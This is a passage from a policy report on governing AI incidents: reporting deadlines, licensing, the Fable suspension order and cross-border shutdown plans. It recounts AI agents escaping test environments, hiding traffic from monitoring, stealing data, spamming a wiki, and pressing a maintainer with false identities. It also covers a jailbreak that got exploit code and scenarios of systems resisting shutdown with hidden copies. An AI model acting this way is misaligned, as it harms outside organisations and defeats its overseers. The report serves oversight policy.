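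After Anthropic's disclosures in October, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy the harm. According to The Insider, that includes notifying those affected. A few days later the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for reporting to federal officials. The disclosure demand is broader than either state law. Those laws cover an incident that has not yet done harm only if a model deceived its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. But "immediately" is hard to apply without knowing whether the time limit runs from the first alert or from confirmation.

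Lehane says that some governments want a deep analysis of an incident, while others want to know at once. Reporting in stages can give them both. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. An AI developer could send a first message of just three sentences, provided it stated plainly what was still uncertain.

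### Whether internal tests count

Most incidents in this dispute happened during training or testing, before any customer was involved. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market or into service. It also excludes models built and used solely for scientific research. A company can therefore argue that the Act, including its duty to report, does not apply to an agent that escapes from a test.

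There are several arguments that the Act covers a model before its release. Staff who use a model for their ordinary work may have put it into service, even if no customer ever sees it. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* notes. The exclusion for testing does not extend to tests in real-world conditions, which would include an agent on somebody else's server. However, the Act seems to refer to planned trials, and the company could reply that it had not planned one.

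*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The hardest case would be a prototype used only for research. Hugging Face would have suffered the same intrusion from such a model, so the Act's exclusion of such prototypes is a poor guide to who needs a warning.

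The Commission may soon have to take a position. It sent each company two requests for information and received the replies on November 24, according to KultureGeek. It asked how many incidents there had been, which affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. Its unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would avoid the exclusion. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. A fine could reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

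### One agent in three countries

Suppose a Californian developer is testing an unreleased agent. On March 2, 2027, the agent escapes its test environment and hides its traffic from the developer's monitoring. It copies patients' addresses from a hospital supplier in Lyon and customers' account details from a bank in Nairobi. It also uses a bird-watching wiki in Osaka as a message board for other agents, leaving 5,000 posts that bury the volunteers' sighting records.

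The developer discovers all this on March 10. It tells the supplier and the bank on March 16.

| Notice | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to the White House | Immediately | March 10 |
| Developer to New York State | 72 hours, if the agent's deception meets the definition | March 13 |
| Developer to the EU's AI Office | 5 days under the code, if it covers internal tests | March 15 |
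| Bank to Kenya's central bank | 24 hours after the bank learns of a significant incident | March 17 |
| Supplier to France's data protection authority | 72 hours after the supplier learns | March 19 |
| Bank to Kenya's data protection commissioner | 72 hours after the bank learns | March 19 |
| Developer to California | 15 days, on the same condition as New York | March 25 |
| Anyone to the wiki's volunteers | None in law | None |

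The EU and state rules require the developer to inform authorities, but not the supplier or the bank, whose own deadlines begin only when they find out. If the developer waited 29 days after discovery, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, the supplier would find out on April 8 and have until April 11 to report. Both companies could meet every deadline that applied to the supplier's data even if no official learned of the theft for 40 days.

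No law sets a deadline for notifying the volunteers in Osaka, because the agent took no personal data from them, hurt nobody and disrupted nothing that a government would call critical. The White House demand might cover them, but it is not a law. They would find 5,000 strange posts and not know whom to ask about them.

In a real incident very like this one, OpenAI's agents left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains that OpenAI treated the episode as a research finding about misalignment and did not follow the security procedure it used for Hugging Face. OpenAI has signed the EU code, but the code's deadlines don't cover this kind of event.

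The company has since widened its practice. MeriTalk reports that it now notifies organisations when misaligned behaviour has harmed their websites, and that it includes "agent spam" in what it looks for. A law could adopt a simple version of this by requiring a developer to tell any outsider whose system its agent changed or entered without permission. The notice could be one paragraph, and the duty need not depend on how serious the harm was.

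### One desk or many

Direct reporting between 10 developers and 50 governments requires 500 working relationships, while reporting through a single hub requires 60. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller version of such a hub, a single entry point for reports that companies must already file under several EU laws.

A hub could have somebody on duty at 2.42 in the morning, and could confirm that a message really came from OpenAI. Confirmation matters because an unexpected email saying that an AI has broken into your server looks much like a scam. A hub could also notice that agents from two developers had used the same flaw, which neither developer would know.

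But a hub adds a step between the developer and the people who need to act. In the Medicare case, the information took nine days to travel within one government, and an international office might not be quicker. A hub run by a government might also hold back a warning for political reasons. Its files would list unrepaired security flaws in other people's systems, which would make it an attractive target.

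The safer arrangement is for the developer to tell the affected organisation directly and send the hub a copy at the same time. Anthropic did roughly this in October, when it notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, according to the Los Angeles Times. The hub can then follow up with recipients who don't answer. But it can't help affected parties the developer hasn't identified, such as the owner of an abandoned wiki, unless the public can also report to the hub.

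### Protecting honest reports

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. He cites work by the think tank GovAI that recommends covering near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reporting.

Companies have reason to be cautious about notifying. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by early October OpenAI faced a subpoena from California's attorney general and a federal consumer protection inquiry that was reportedly about to escalate. Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach was a crime. A developer that never searched its old logs would have avoided these problems, at least for a while.

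American aviation offers one model for protecting people who report. Pilots can send confidential reports to a system run by NASA, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it involved a crime or an accident. SB 53 gives AI developers weaker protection. It exempts incident reports from California's public records law but does not stop the state from acting on them.

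Copying the aviation rule in full would be too generous to developers, because a pilot's mistake also endangers the pilot, while a developer's agent puts other people's servers at risk. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician quoted by the Cyprus Mail, says policymakers should consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. An organisation that has spent €40,000 searching its logs will also want to be reimbursed.

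A narrower protection could cover the report but not the underlying facts. A court could not use the company's written analysis against it, but could still demand the original logs and hear from the engineers. Victims could still claim their losses. The protection would lapse if the company missed the deadline or left out a victim it knew about. Lawyers would argue about where analysis ends and fact begins, and some companies would still say as little as they could.

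Governments also need outside scrutiny. OpenAI's email took nine days to reach Australia's central offices, and the details of that delay became public only because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the correspondence.

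## Licensing: what to require before release and when to withdraw permission

OpenAI gave notice about the Medicare portal after an agent had acted. Licensing lets an authority ask some of its questions before a developer trains, uses or releases a model.

In reactor licensing, the finding that protective measures "can and will be taken" rests on FEMA's review of the state and local plans and the NRC's review of the operator's plan. FEMA's findings are presumed correct unless someone rebuts them. Under the rule in eCFR's *Emergency plans*, an operator may load fuel and run tests at up to 5% of full power before anyone has approved the state and local plans. The finding doesn't have to be made again when a licence is renewed.

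"Can" and "will" are separate requirements, because a county may have enough buses to evacuate a town and still refuse to send them. Local authorities near the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island refused even to plan for an evacuation.

### How Shoreham got a licence and never opened

The Long Island Lighting Company conceived the plant in 1965 and finished it in 1984, ten years late, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. Water surrounds Long Island on three sides, and its roads are busy even on a normal day. State and local officials argued that residents could not evacuate after an accident and refused to help draw up a plan, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. Suffolk County made it a crime to play the part of a county official in an emergency test that the county legislature opposed. A federal court overturned that law in February 1986, according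 to the Environmental Law Reporter (1986).

The NRC then adopted a rule that lets the operator submit its own plan for the surrounding area when governments refuse to take part. The operator must show that the refusal is the main reason it can't meet the usual standards, that it has made a sustained effort to persuade the governments to take part, and that its plan would still protect the public. The NRC may presume that officials would generally follow the operator's plan in a real emergency.

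Shoreham's owner called this "realism", and a licensing board agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel OKs License for N.Y. Nuclear Plant*. It is a reasonable guess about what a police chief would want to do, but a chief who had never rehearsed the plan would probably carry it out slowly.

In April 1989 the NRC voted 4 to 0 to let Shoreham run at full power. The Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power* reported that it was the first American plant licensed on the basis of a company's own emergency plan. According to *Fission Stories #74* (Lochbaum, 2012), the owner had already agreed, six weeks before the vote, to let a state agency take over the plant for a dollar. The reactor had cost more than $5 billion and never ran above its 5% test level.

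The county therefore ended up with no legal veto. But the company needed its roads and police, and the county helped make the plant unaffordable by withholding its cooperation for years. Rising costs, wider public opposition and a state threat to take over the company also contributed.

### A veto with no neighbours

People who live near AI data centres have some power over them. In November 2026, American voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The usual complaints concern energy and the environment. Keeping a data centre out of a county does not make the county any less exposed to a model running in the next state.

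Suffolk County mattered because the plan depended on it. For AI, the closest equivalent is whoever would have to carry out the protective measures. If a model is good at hacking, this includes the maintainers of widely used software and the hospitals and water companies that install their fixes. If it could help somebody make a pathogen, this includes companies that sell synthetic DNA. Before release, a regulator could ask these groups whether they have what they need and whether they will act.

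Giving each of them a veto would stop nearly everything. If a release needed the consent of 50 governments, and each independently had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance of approval would be:

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

Governments often follow one another, so the real chance might be higher. But a single government could still block a foreign company's product to help its own companies.

A right to delay seems more workable. Suppose the maintainers of an operating system need 30 days to repair flaws that a new model has found. The regulator could hold the release for 30 days, or refuse and publish its reasons. Anthropic voluntarily did something similar when it first shared its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, with a limited group of organisations. About 200 firms had access by June 2026 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider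 use*).

But Anthropic chose those firms. A small hospital with old software had no say, even though it may be the last to install the fixes. A regulator would have to decide who represents it.

### Licensing the training, the release or the evidence

In 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that governments consider requiring licences to deploy the most capable models, and possibly to develop them. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and could be excessive for the models of the time.

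A deployment licence resembles the approval of a new medicine. The developer finishes the model, submits test results and waits for an answer. This review comes too late if the model is stolen before release or, as in the Hugging Face case, escapes during a test.

A development licence would apply before training starts. It could require secure storage for the weights, a sealed test environment and a tested way to halt every job. Nobody knows at that stage what the model will be able to do, so the regulator would have to judge the developer instead.

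Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, ties permission to deploy a frontier model to a "national security case", which the provider writes before deployment. The case argues from evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy. Anything that later weakens the case counts as an incident. The provider reports it to a government agency, which helps change the provider's safety and security procedures.

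Suppose a case rests on these claims:

- nobody outside the company has the weights
- safeguards block at least 99% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack
- staff can halt any agent within ten minutes

None of the earlier definitions clearly covered the Dublin theft, but it disproves the claim about the weights even before anyone has used a copy. If staff need two hours to stop an escaped agent, as OpenAI's did in September, the claim about halting has failed, even if the agent did no harm.

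The method depends on the provider making claims specific enough for an incident to disprove. Almost no incident could disprove a promise of "reasonable safeguards", so a cautious lawyer will prefer that wording. A regulator would need to require numerical claims. It would also need to grade incidents by severity, because users constantly find small ways round a model's safeguards, and few of these should put a licence at risk.

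### What review exists in late 2026

The United States has no general law that makes developers get approval before release. The White House considered one, and in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, who heads its National Economic Council, compared the idea to the review of new drugs, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order of June 2 instead set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order rules out reading that scheme as a licensing requirement.

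Officials finished the White House framework for testing AI models by early August but had not published it by mid-September. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that outsiders could not tell what standards the models had to meet. Neither officials nor companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI said it had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive.

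The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government act against a competitor. The administration cleared a broad launch of the model on July 8.

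The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models but doesn't make them wait for approval. Since 2023, China has required public chatbots and similar services that could sway opinion to pass a security assessment and register. China's rules focus on services and their public output, so they may not cover an agent in a private test.

Several American bills would go further than the voluntary scheme.

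| Bill | Before release | If the government objects |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Developer submits to tests by the Energy Department | Fines of $1 million a day for deploying without complying |
| American AI Security Act (November 2026) | The National Security Agency reviews the model for 30 days, and may take 30 more | Developer must generally follow its recommendations |
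| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Developer publishes a report on the model, but needs no approval | The commerce secretary may suspend the model in an emergency |

The American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the government missed the review deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Delay would therefore hurt the reviewer, whereas at Shoreham it hurt the applicant. A reviewer with too few staff to meet the deadline might allow the release of a model it had not finished reviewing.

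None of these bills is law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who introduced the FRONTIER Act, hoped in September for a hearing in November. Democrats have since won majorities in both houses, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is still unclear what any AI legislation will look like.

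### What can still be undone

The right moment to demand proof depends on whether the developer can reverse the step it wants to take.

| Step | What the developer can take back | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model, if it tracks every copy | Anything an agent did on outside systems |
| Access for vetted users | Each organisation's access | Their past results |
| API access for the public | Everyone's access | Past results, and models trained on them |
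| Open weights | Its own download page | Every copy |

The Hugging Face break-in began during internal use, which is often the least regulated step and looks like the safest because the developer controls the computers and knows the users. A permit for internal use should therefore depend on the test environment and the off switch, and can leave out most conditions about customers.

Vetted release adds outsiders whom the developer can identify and contact, so it is a good stage for learning what a model does in ordinary use. It resembles low-power testing at a reactor, but it limits the danger less reliably than low power does, because one careless partner could leak a password to a fully capable model.

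A public API lets anyone try to defeat the model's safeguards. The regulator should ask for tests by people who have tried hard to defeat them, and for evidence that the provider can withdraw one version without interrupting work at the clinics that depend on it. If the weights are open, the tests have to cover the model without its safeguards.

An invented example shows how much the difference between hosted and open models matters. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of containing a dangerous ability that testers have missed, and that would cause €1 million of damage a day once people found it. If the model is hosted, the provider notices and withdraws it after 30 days. If it is open, copies stay useful to attackers for two years.

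| Release | Damage if the ability exists | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted | €30 million | €1.5 million |
| Open, with no similar model coming | €730 million | €36.5 million |
| Open, with a similar open model due in 180 days | €180 million | €9 million |

The last row includes only the damage that this release adds, because attackers would have had another model after 180 days anyway. A review that catches half of such abilities is worth up to €750,000 before the hosted release, and between €4.5 million and €18.25 million before the open one. A licence fee or a month's delay could therefore be justified for the open release even if it isn't for the hosted one.

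Developers can also move through the steps in order, using each to collect evidence for the next. Six months of hosted use would reveal many faults that laboratory tests miss, but not what people might do with the safeguards removed.

### The case for open release, and against licensing

The main attraction of open weights is the same permanence that worries regulators. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model can keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives an order from a foreign government. The hospital can also keep patients' records on its own machines. Researchers can examine the model directly without asking the developer for access, and a small security firm can use it without being approved as a trusted partner.

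If the model that the 40 clinics use to sort referrals is suspended, they could fall back on an older open model, which no suspension can switch off. This argument for open release is strongest for models that add little to what attackers already have. It is weak for the first model that can give serious help with a biological weapon, because the clinics don't need that ability and nobody could withdraw it after release.

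Licensing has drawbacks, including delay. If a developer produces a new version every six weeks and a review takes 60 days, the next version is ready before the regulator has finished reviewing the last. Firms would either wait or describe each change as too small to need a review. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that compulsory testing would divert time and money from keeping America's lead in AI, and quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who called the 2025 bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI."

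A licence can also protect the companies that already have one from competition, because OpenAI and Anthropic can employ a department to deal with regulators and a start-up with 12 staff can't. High thresholds reduce this problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, the heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development.

Political favouritism is harder to prevent with a threshold. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical administration that secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election, but not the other's. It adds that a president could hold up one company's model while clearing a rival's. Published criteria and appeals to a court would make either kind of favouritism harder to hide.

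The most serious objection is that regulators may not know enough to decide. A nuclear regulator can compare a projected dose, however uncertain, with a limit in rem, but AI has no equivalent unit. Two of the bills use training compute as a proxy, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the 2025 bill leaves any change to that definition to Congress. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, a model trained in 2027 could be well below the threshold and just as dangerous as one slightly above it in 2026.

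Government testers would also need access. The 2025 bill would let the energy secretary demand a model's weights, which would create another place to steal them from. Testing on the developer's machines avoids that, though the testers then depend on the company they are checking. Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman behind the American AI Security Act, argues that outside testing firms lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

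Slow reviews and weak expertise are reasons to require advance approval only for steps that nobody can reverse, but they do little to justify releasing a model without any check when the release can't be undone.

### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted partners, for defending computer systems. A person close to the company told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

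Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, forbidding it to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban applied wherever that person was, including Anthropic's own offices in San Francisco. The order took effect at once and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

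Nationality is a poor boundary even for a company with more time. If 100 million people use a model, 80 million of them are foreign nationals, and a passport check wrongly admits 1% of those, the company would break the order 800,000 times. Many requests also come from software rather than a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that the restriction could extend to API calls, autonomous agents and tools that pass on employees' requests. If a sales program serves offices in Chicago and Lyon through one account, the provider sees only that account.

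The boundary was also a poor match for the danger, since it permitted an American criminal but excluded a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who might have repaired the fault.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. Both accounts can be true if Lutnick stated the concern without giving evidence for it.

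The letter was a response to a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration says Anthropic did not respond seriously when Amazon raised the problem, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

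In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic objected within hours in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws Fable found were minor, already known, and could be found by other public models without a jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that unlocked a wide range of abilities. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no leading developer could release anything.

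The company later tested eight other models, including three from competitors, on the exploit that had caused concern. All eight, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, produced the same demonstration. If that result is right, keeping Fable from Chinese intelligence officers would not have denied them this particular ability.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but other laboratories could easily repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The Commerce Department has released much less for the public to examine.

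The order is easier to defend on the basis of what officials could have known on the first day. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and Anthropic describes Mythos as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. When someone gets around them, nobody can tell in the first hour how much more the jailbreak will expose. Access to a hosted model can be restored a week later, but an attack on a power company can't be reversed. That would justify a short pause for every user while experts examined the jailbreak. It does little to justify treating users differently by nationality, or leaving the company to guess what would satisfy the government.

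The legal basis was also uncertain. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technologies, and one expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before. Others pointed out that existing export rules do not control the use of a hosted model over a network. On June 18 four members of Congress, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick asking for the evidence, the criteria for restoring access and the name of whoever would decide. They also asked whether Anthropic had received a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

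### The way back

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove says the list covers more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". Fable remained unavailable.

So the version with fewer safeguards returned first. That makes sense if the danger lies in who uses a model, because the government knew who was on the list. The list also replaced a boundary that Anthropic couldn't check with one it could, since an engineer can look up an organisation's account in seconds.

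The government withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and deal with them
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government

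He added that the department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. According to Anthropic, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, it is unclear what justified the shutdown.

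The dispute showed that there was no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. A scale like this would have given both sides something more definite to argue about on June 12. However, a regulator should not let developers do all the scoring.

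Customers learned that a model can disappear on a Friday evening. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" in Washington's hands, and said it showed why the EU needs AI of its own. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. That threat may well lead companies to submit more models for testing, but it will work only while they believe the government will use it fairly.

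### What a suspension order needs

A provider must be able to tell who or what an order covers from information it already holds, in the time it has. It can usually do this for account names, organisations, model versions and functions such as running code, but not for nationality. On June 12 the government could have asked Anthropic to block all requests to look for software flaws until it had repaired the safeguard. That would have frustrated many programmers, and the jailbreak might still have worked for a while, but most of Fable's users could have kept working.

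The order also needs to give a reason that the developer can test. An engineer can work on a fix if told that a specific prompt makes the model write working attack code, but not if told only that foreign spies might use the model. If publishing the details would help attackers, officials can give them to the developer privately and publish a summary.

An expiry date makes officials review the evidence again. Without one, an emergency measure can continue because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. The terms for return show the developer what to fix and stop the government from adding demands as it goes along.

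The FRONTIER Act would write most of this into law. The comparison below uses the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Element | June 12 order | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | All foreign nationals | May be limited to certain people, uses, means of access or missing safeguards |
| Reason | A feared use, without public evidence | Preliminary basis at first, then written facts and reasons |
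| End date | None made public | 45 days, then 90, renewable on a new finding |
| Terms for return | Public only when the controls ended | In the order itself |

Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, 2027. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the secretary must then decide within 30 days, by April 10 at the latest. The government must show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the secretary issues no final order, the suspension ends by April 15. A final order issued on April 15 would run until July 14. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

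Even this timetable is slow for a business. Fable was back after 18 days, before the deadline for a decision from a hearing would have passed. The courts generally could not review an order until it became final, so a mistaken one might stand for six weeks before a judge saw it. The bill allows this real drawback so that officials can act before they are certain.

The bill might not have applied to Fable. It requires an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. For hacking tools, the model must give help that isn't publicly available elsewhere, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the help Fable gave was. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026), the bill's procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a government that gave another reason,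 such as foreign military use, could perhaps still send a letter like the one of June 12.

Suspension also requires early warning. The bill would require the largest developers to employ an independent verifier with continuous access to their records. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. This is close to having a national security case continually reviewed, and it is stricter than the rule for renewing a reactor licence. Because the developer would choose and presumably pay its verifier, the bill would also have Congress's auditors report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

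An order under the bill would cover altered versions of the model, as well as models trained after the order and based largely on the original model's outputs. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly helped them to defy it. In the Dublin case, the developer would have to stop using its own copy, but the order would not bind the customer in São Paulo, who has never dealt with the developer or heard of the order.

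## Assigning authority across borders and testing the plan

To stop the copy in São Paulo, somebody in Ireland would have to ask somebody in Brazil. For a nuclear plant, planners can use a map to work out whom to contact, because the land inside a planning zone lies in particular counties, each with its own emergency manager and police. If they widen the zone, the map shows which other counties to include.

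A list of accounts and servers doesn't show who has authority over them. The plan therefore has to name a lead body, give an official the legal right to order a halt, list contacts who answer at any hour, and set out what happens when a copy or server is in another country.

A workable rule would give the lead to the country that can stop the activity fastest. For a hosted model or an agent, that is usually the country where the operator is. Stolen copies have no single operator, so each country would deal with the servers in its territory, and the developer's home country would keep a shared list of copies.

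A British case shows how the rule would work. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran agents that took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer, who refused. The developer and the maintainer could each have been in a different country, but the institute was running the agents, so Britain would have led. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, which recounts the case, argues for a standard record that countries can share, covering the agent's task, the limit it broke, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

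The lead body also needs people who can examine a model. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Europe has the legal authority to test the most sensitive models but, unlike Britain, has no trusted body to do it. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, want the EU to monitor agents in real time and depend less on American models. If European officials can't test models or monitor agents themselves, they may have to rely on what the American company responsible for an incident chooses to tell them.

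Police already have a network of contacts for computer crime. The Budapest Convention of 2001 requires each member country to keep a contact point open day and night. Members can also ask one another to quickly preserve computer data for at least 60 days. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) suggests the convention as a model for investigating AI misuse across borders. Brazil belongs to the convention, but China and Russia do not.

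The convention could preserve the São Paulo server's logs, but that wouldn't stop a model, and a formal request to seize a machine can take months. Countries could agree to pause a named job for 24 hours when a foreign government asks, while their own officials check the evidence. They would not need identical laws for this. *Physical AI* (2026) makes a similar point about investigations and recommends compatible procedures and reliable ways to identify models.

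### Four proposals

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should start an emergency response. They recommend that governments:

- agree on a definition and on criteria for detecting such an incident
- track computing resources
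- consider making developers report risks and incidents
- protect employees who raise the alarm

Developers should write escalation procedures, practise them regularly, and prepare containment measures that are fast and flexible. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also says that policymakers lack a shared, usable understanding of "loss of control". RAND recommends better international coordination among developers, AI safety institutes and government departments, but does not specify who should contact whom.

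*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) is more specific about what to switch off. Its framework for potentially catastrophic incidents has three classes of response.

| Class | Largest shutdown | If an AI system resists control | If control fails by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems | Automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
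| 1 | Cloud regions, networks or robots | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power | National emergency shutdowns |
| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Shutdown despite catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns across several countries |

When a system resists, officials escalate one step at a time, with each step requiring higher authority, and keep each restriction in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. The system may have hidden dormant copies of itself, so lifting restrictions too early could undo the response. Accidents call for circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt stock trading in a crash.

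Automatic shutdown suits a data centre better than a national grid. A circuit breaker that checks for danger every minute, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, would make 525,600 checks a year and cause a mistaken shutdown about once every two years. Gruetzemacher generally advises against circuit breakers for Class 2.

Gruetzemacher's classes measure how much infrastructure responders disrupt, which is a poor guide to how many governments they must call. The incident in which an agent entered Australia's Medicare portal required only Class 0 measures but involved two countries. Gruetzemacher leaves geopolitics out of the framework, but he notes that a global response would require either coordinating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

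China already has a national chain of command for emergencies. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides the handling of any emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Guidelines from a national standards committee apply these phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

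Zhang and colleagues think Chinese rules still focus on harmful content and ordinary security problems, and do too little about catastrophes. They want regulators to require a "frontier safety policy" from each leading developer. In it, the developer would say in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what it would do then. For example, it might promise to restrict access to a model's weights if the model helps amateurs write working attack code.

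This would warn Chinese officials before an incident, but it fits mainly into the prevention and monitoring phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. If a Chinese developer had already published the weights, the chain of command could not reach a copy in Brazil.

Safety policies also tend to cover only one company. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for the same set of scenarios. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation would do and what resources it has set aside. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

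Suppose two developers each tell their hospital customers to switch to the other's model in an emergency. Neither fallback works if a flaw in shared software forces both companies to halt, even though each plan looks sound by itself. A registry could reveal this problem before an incident.

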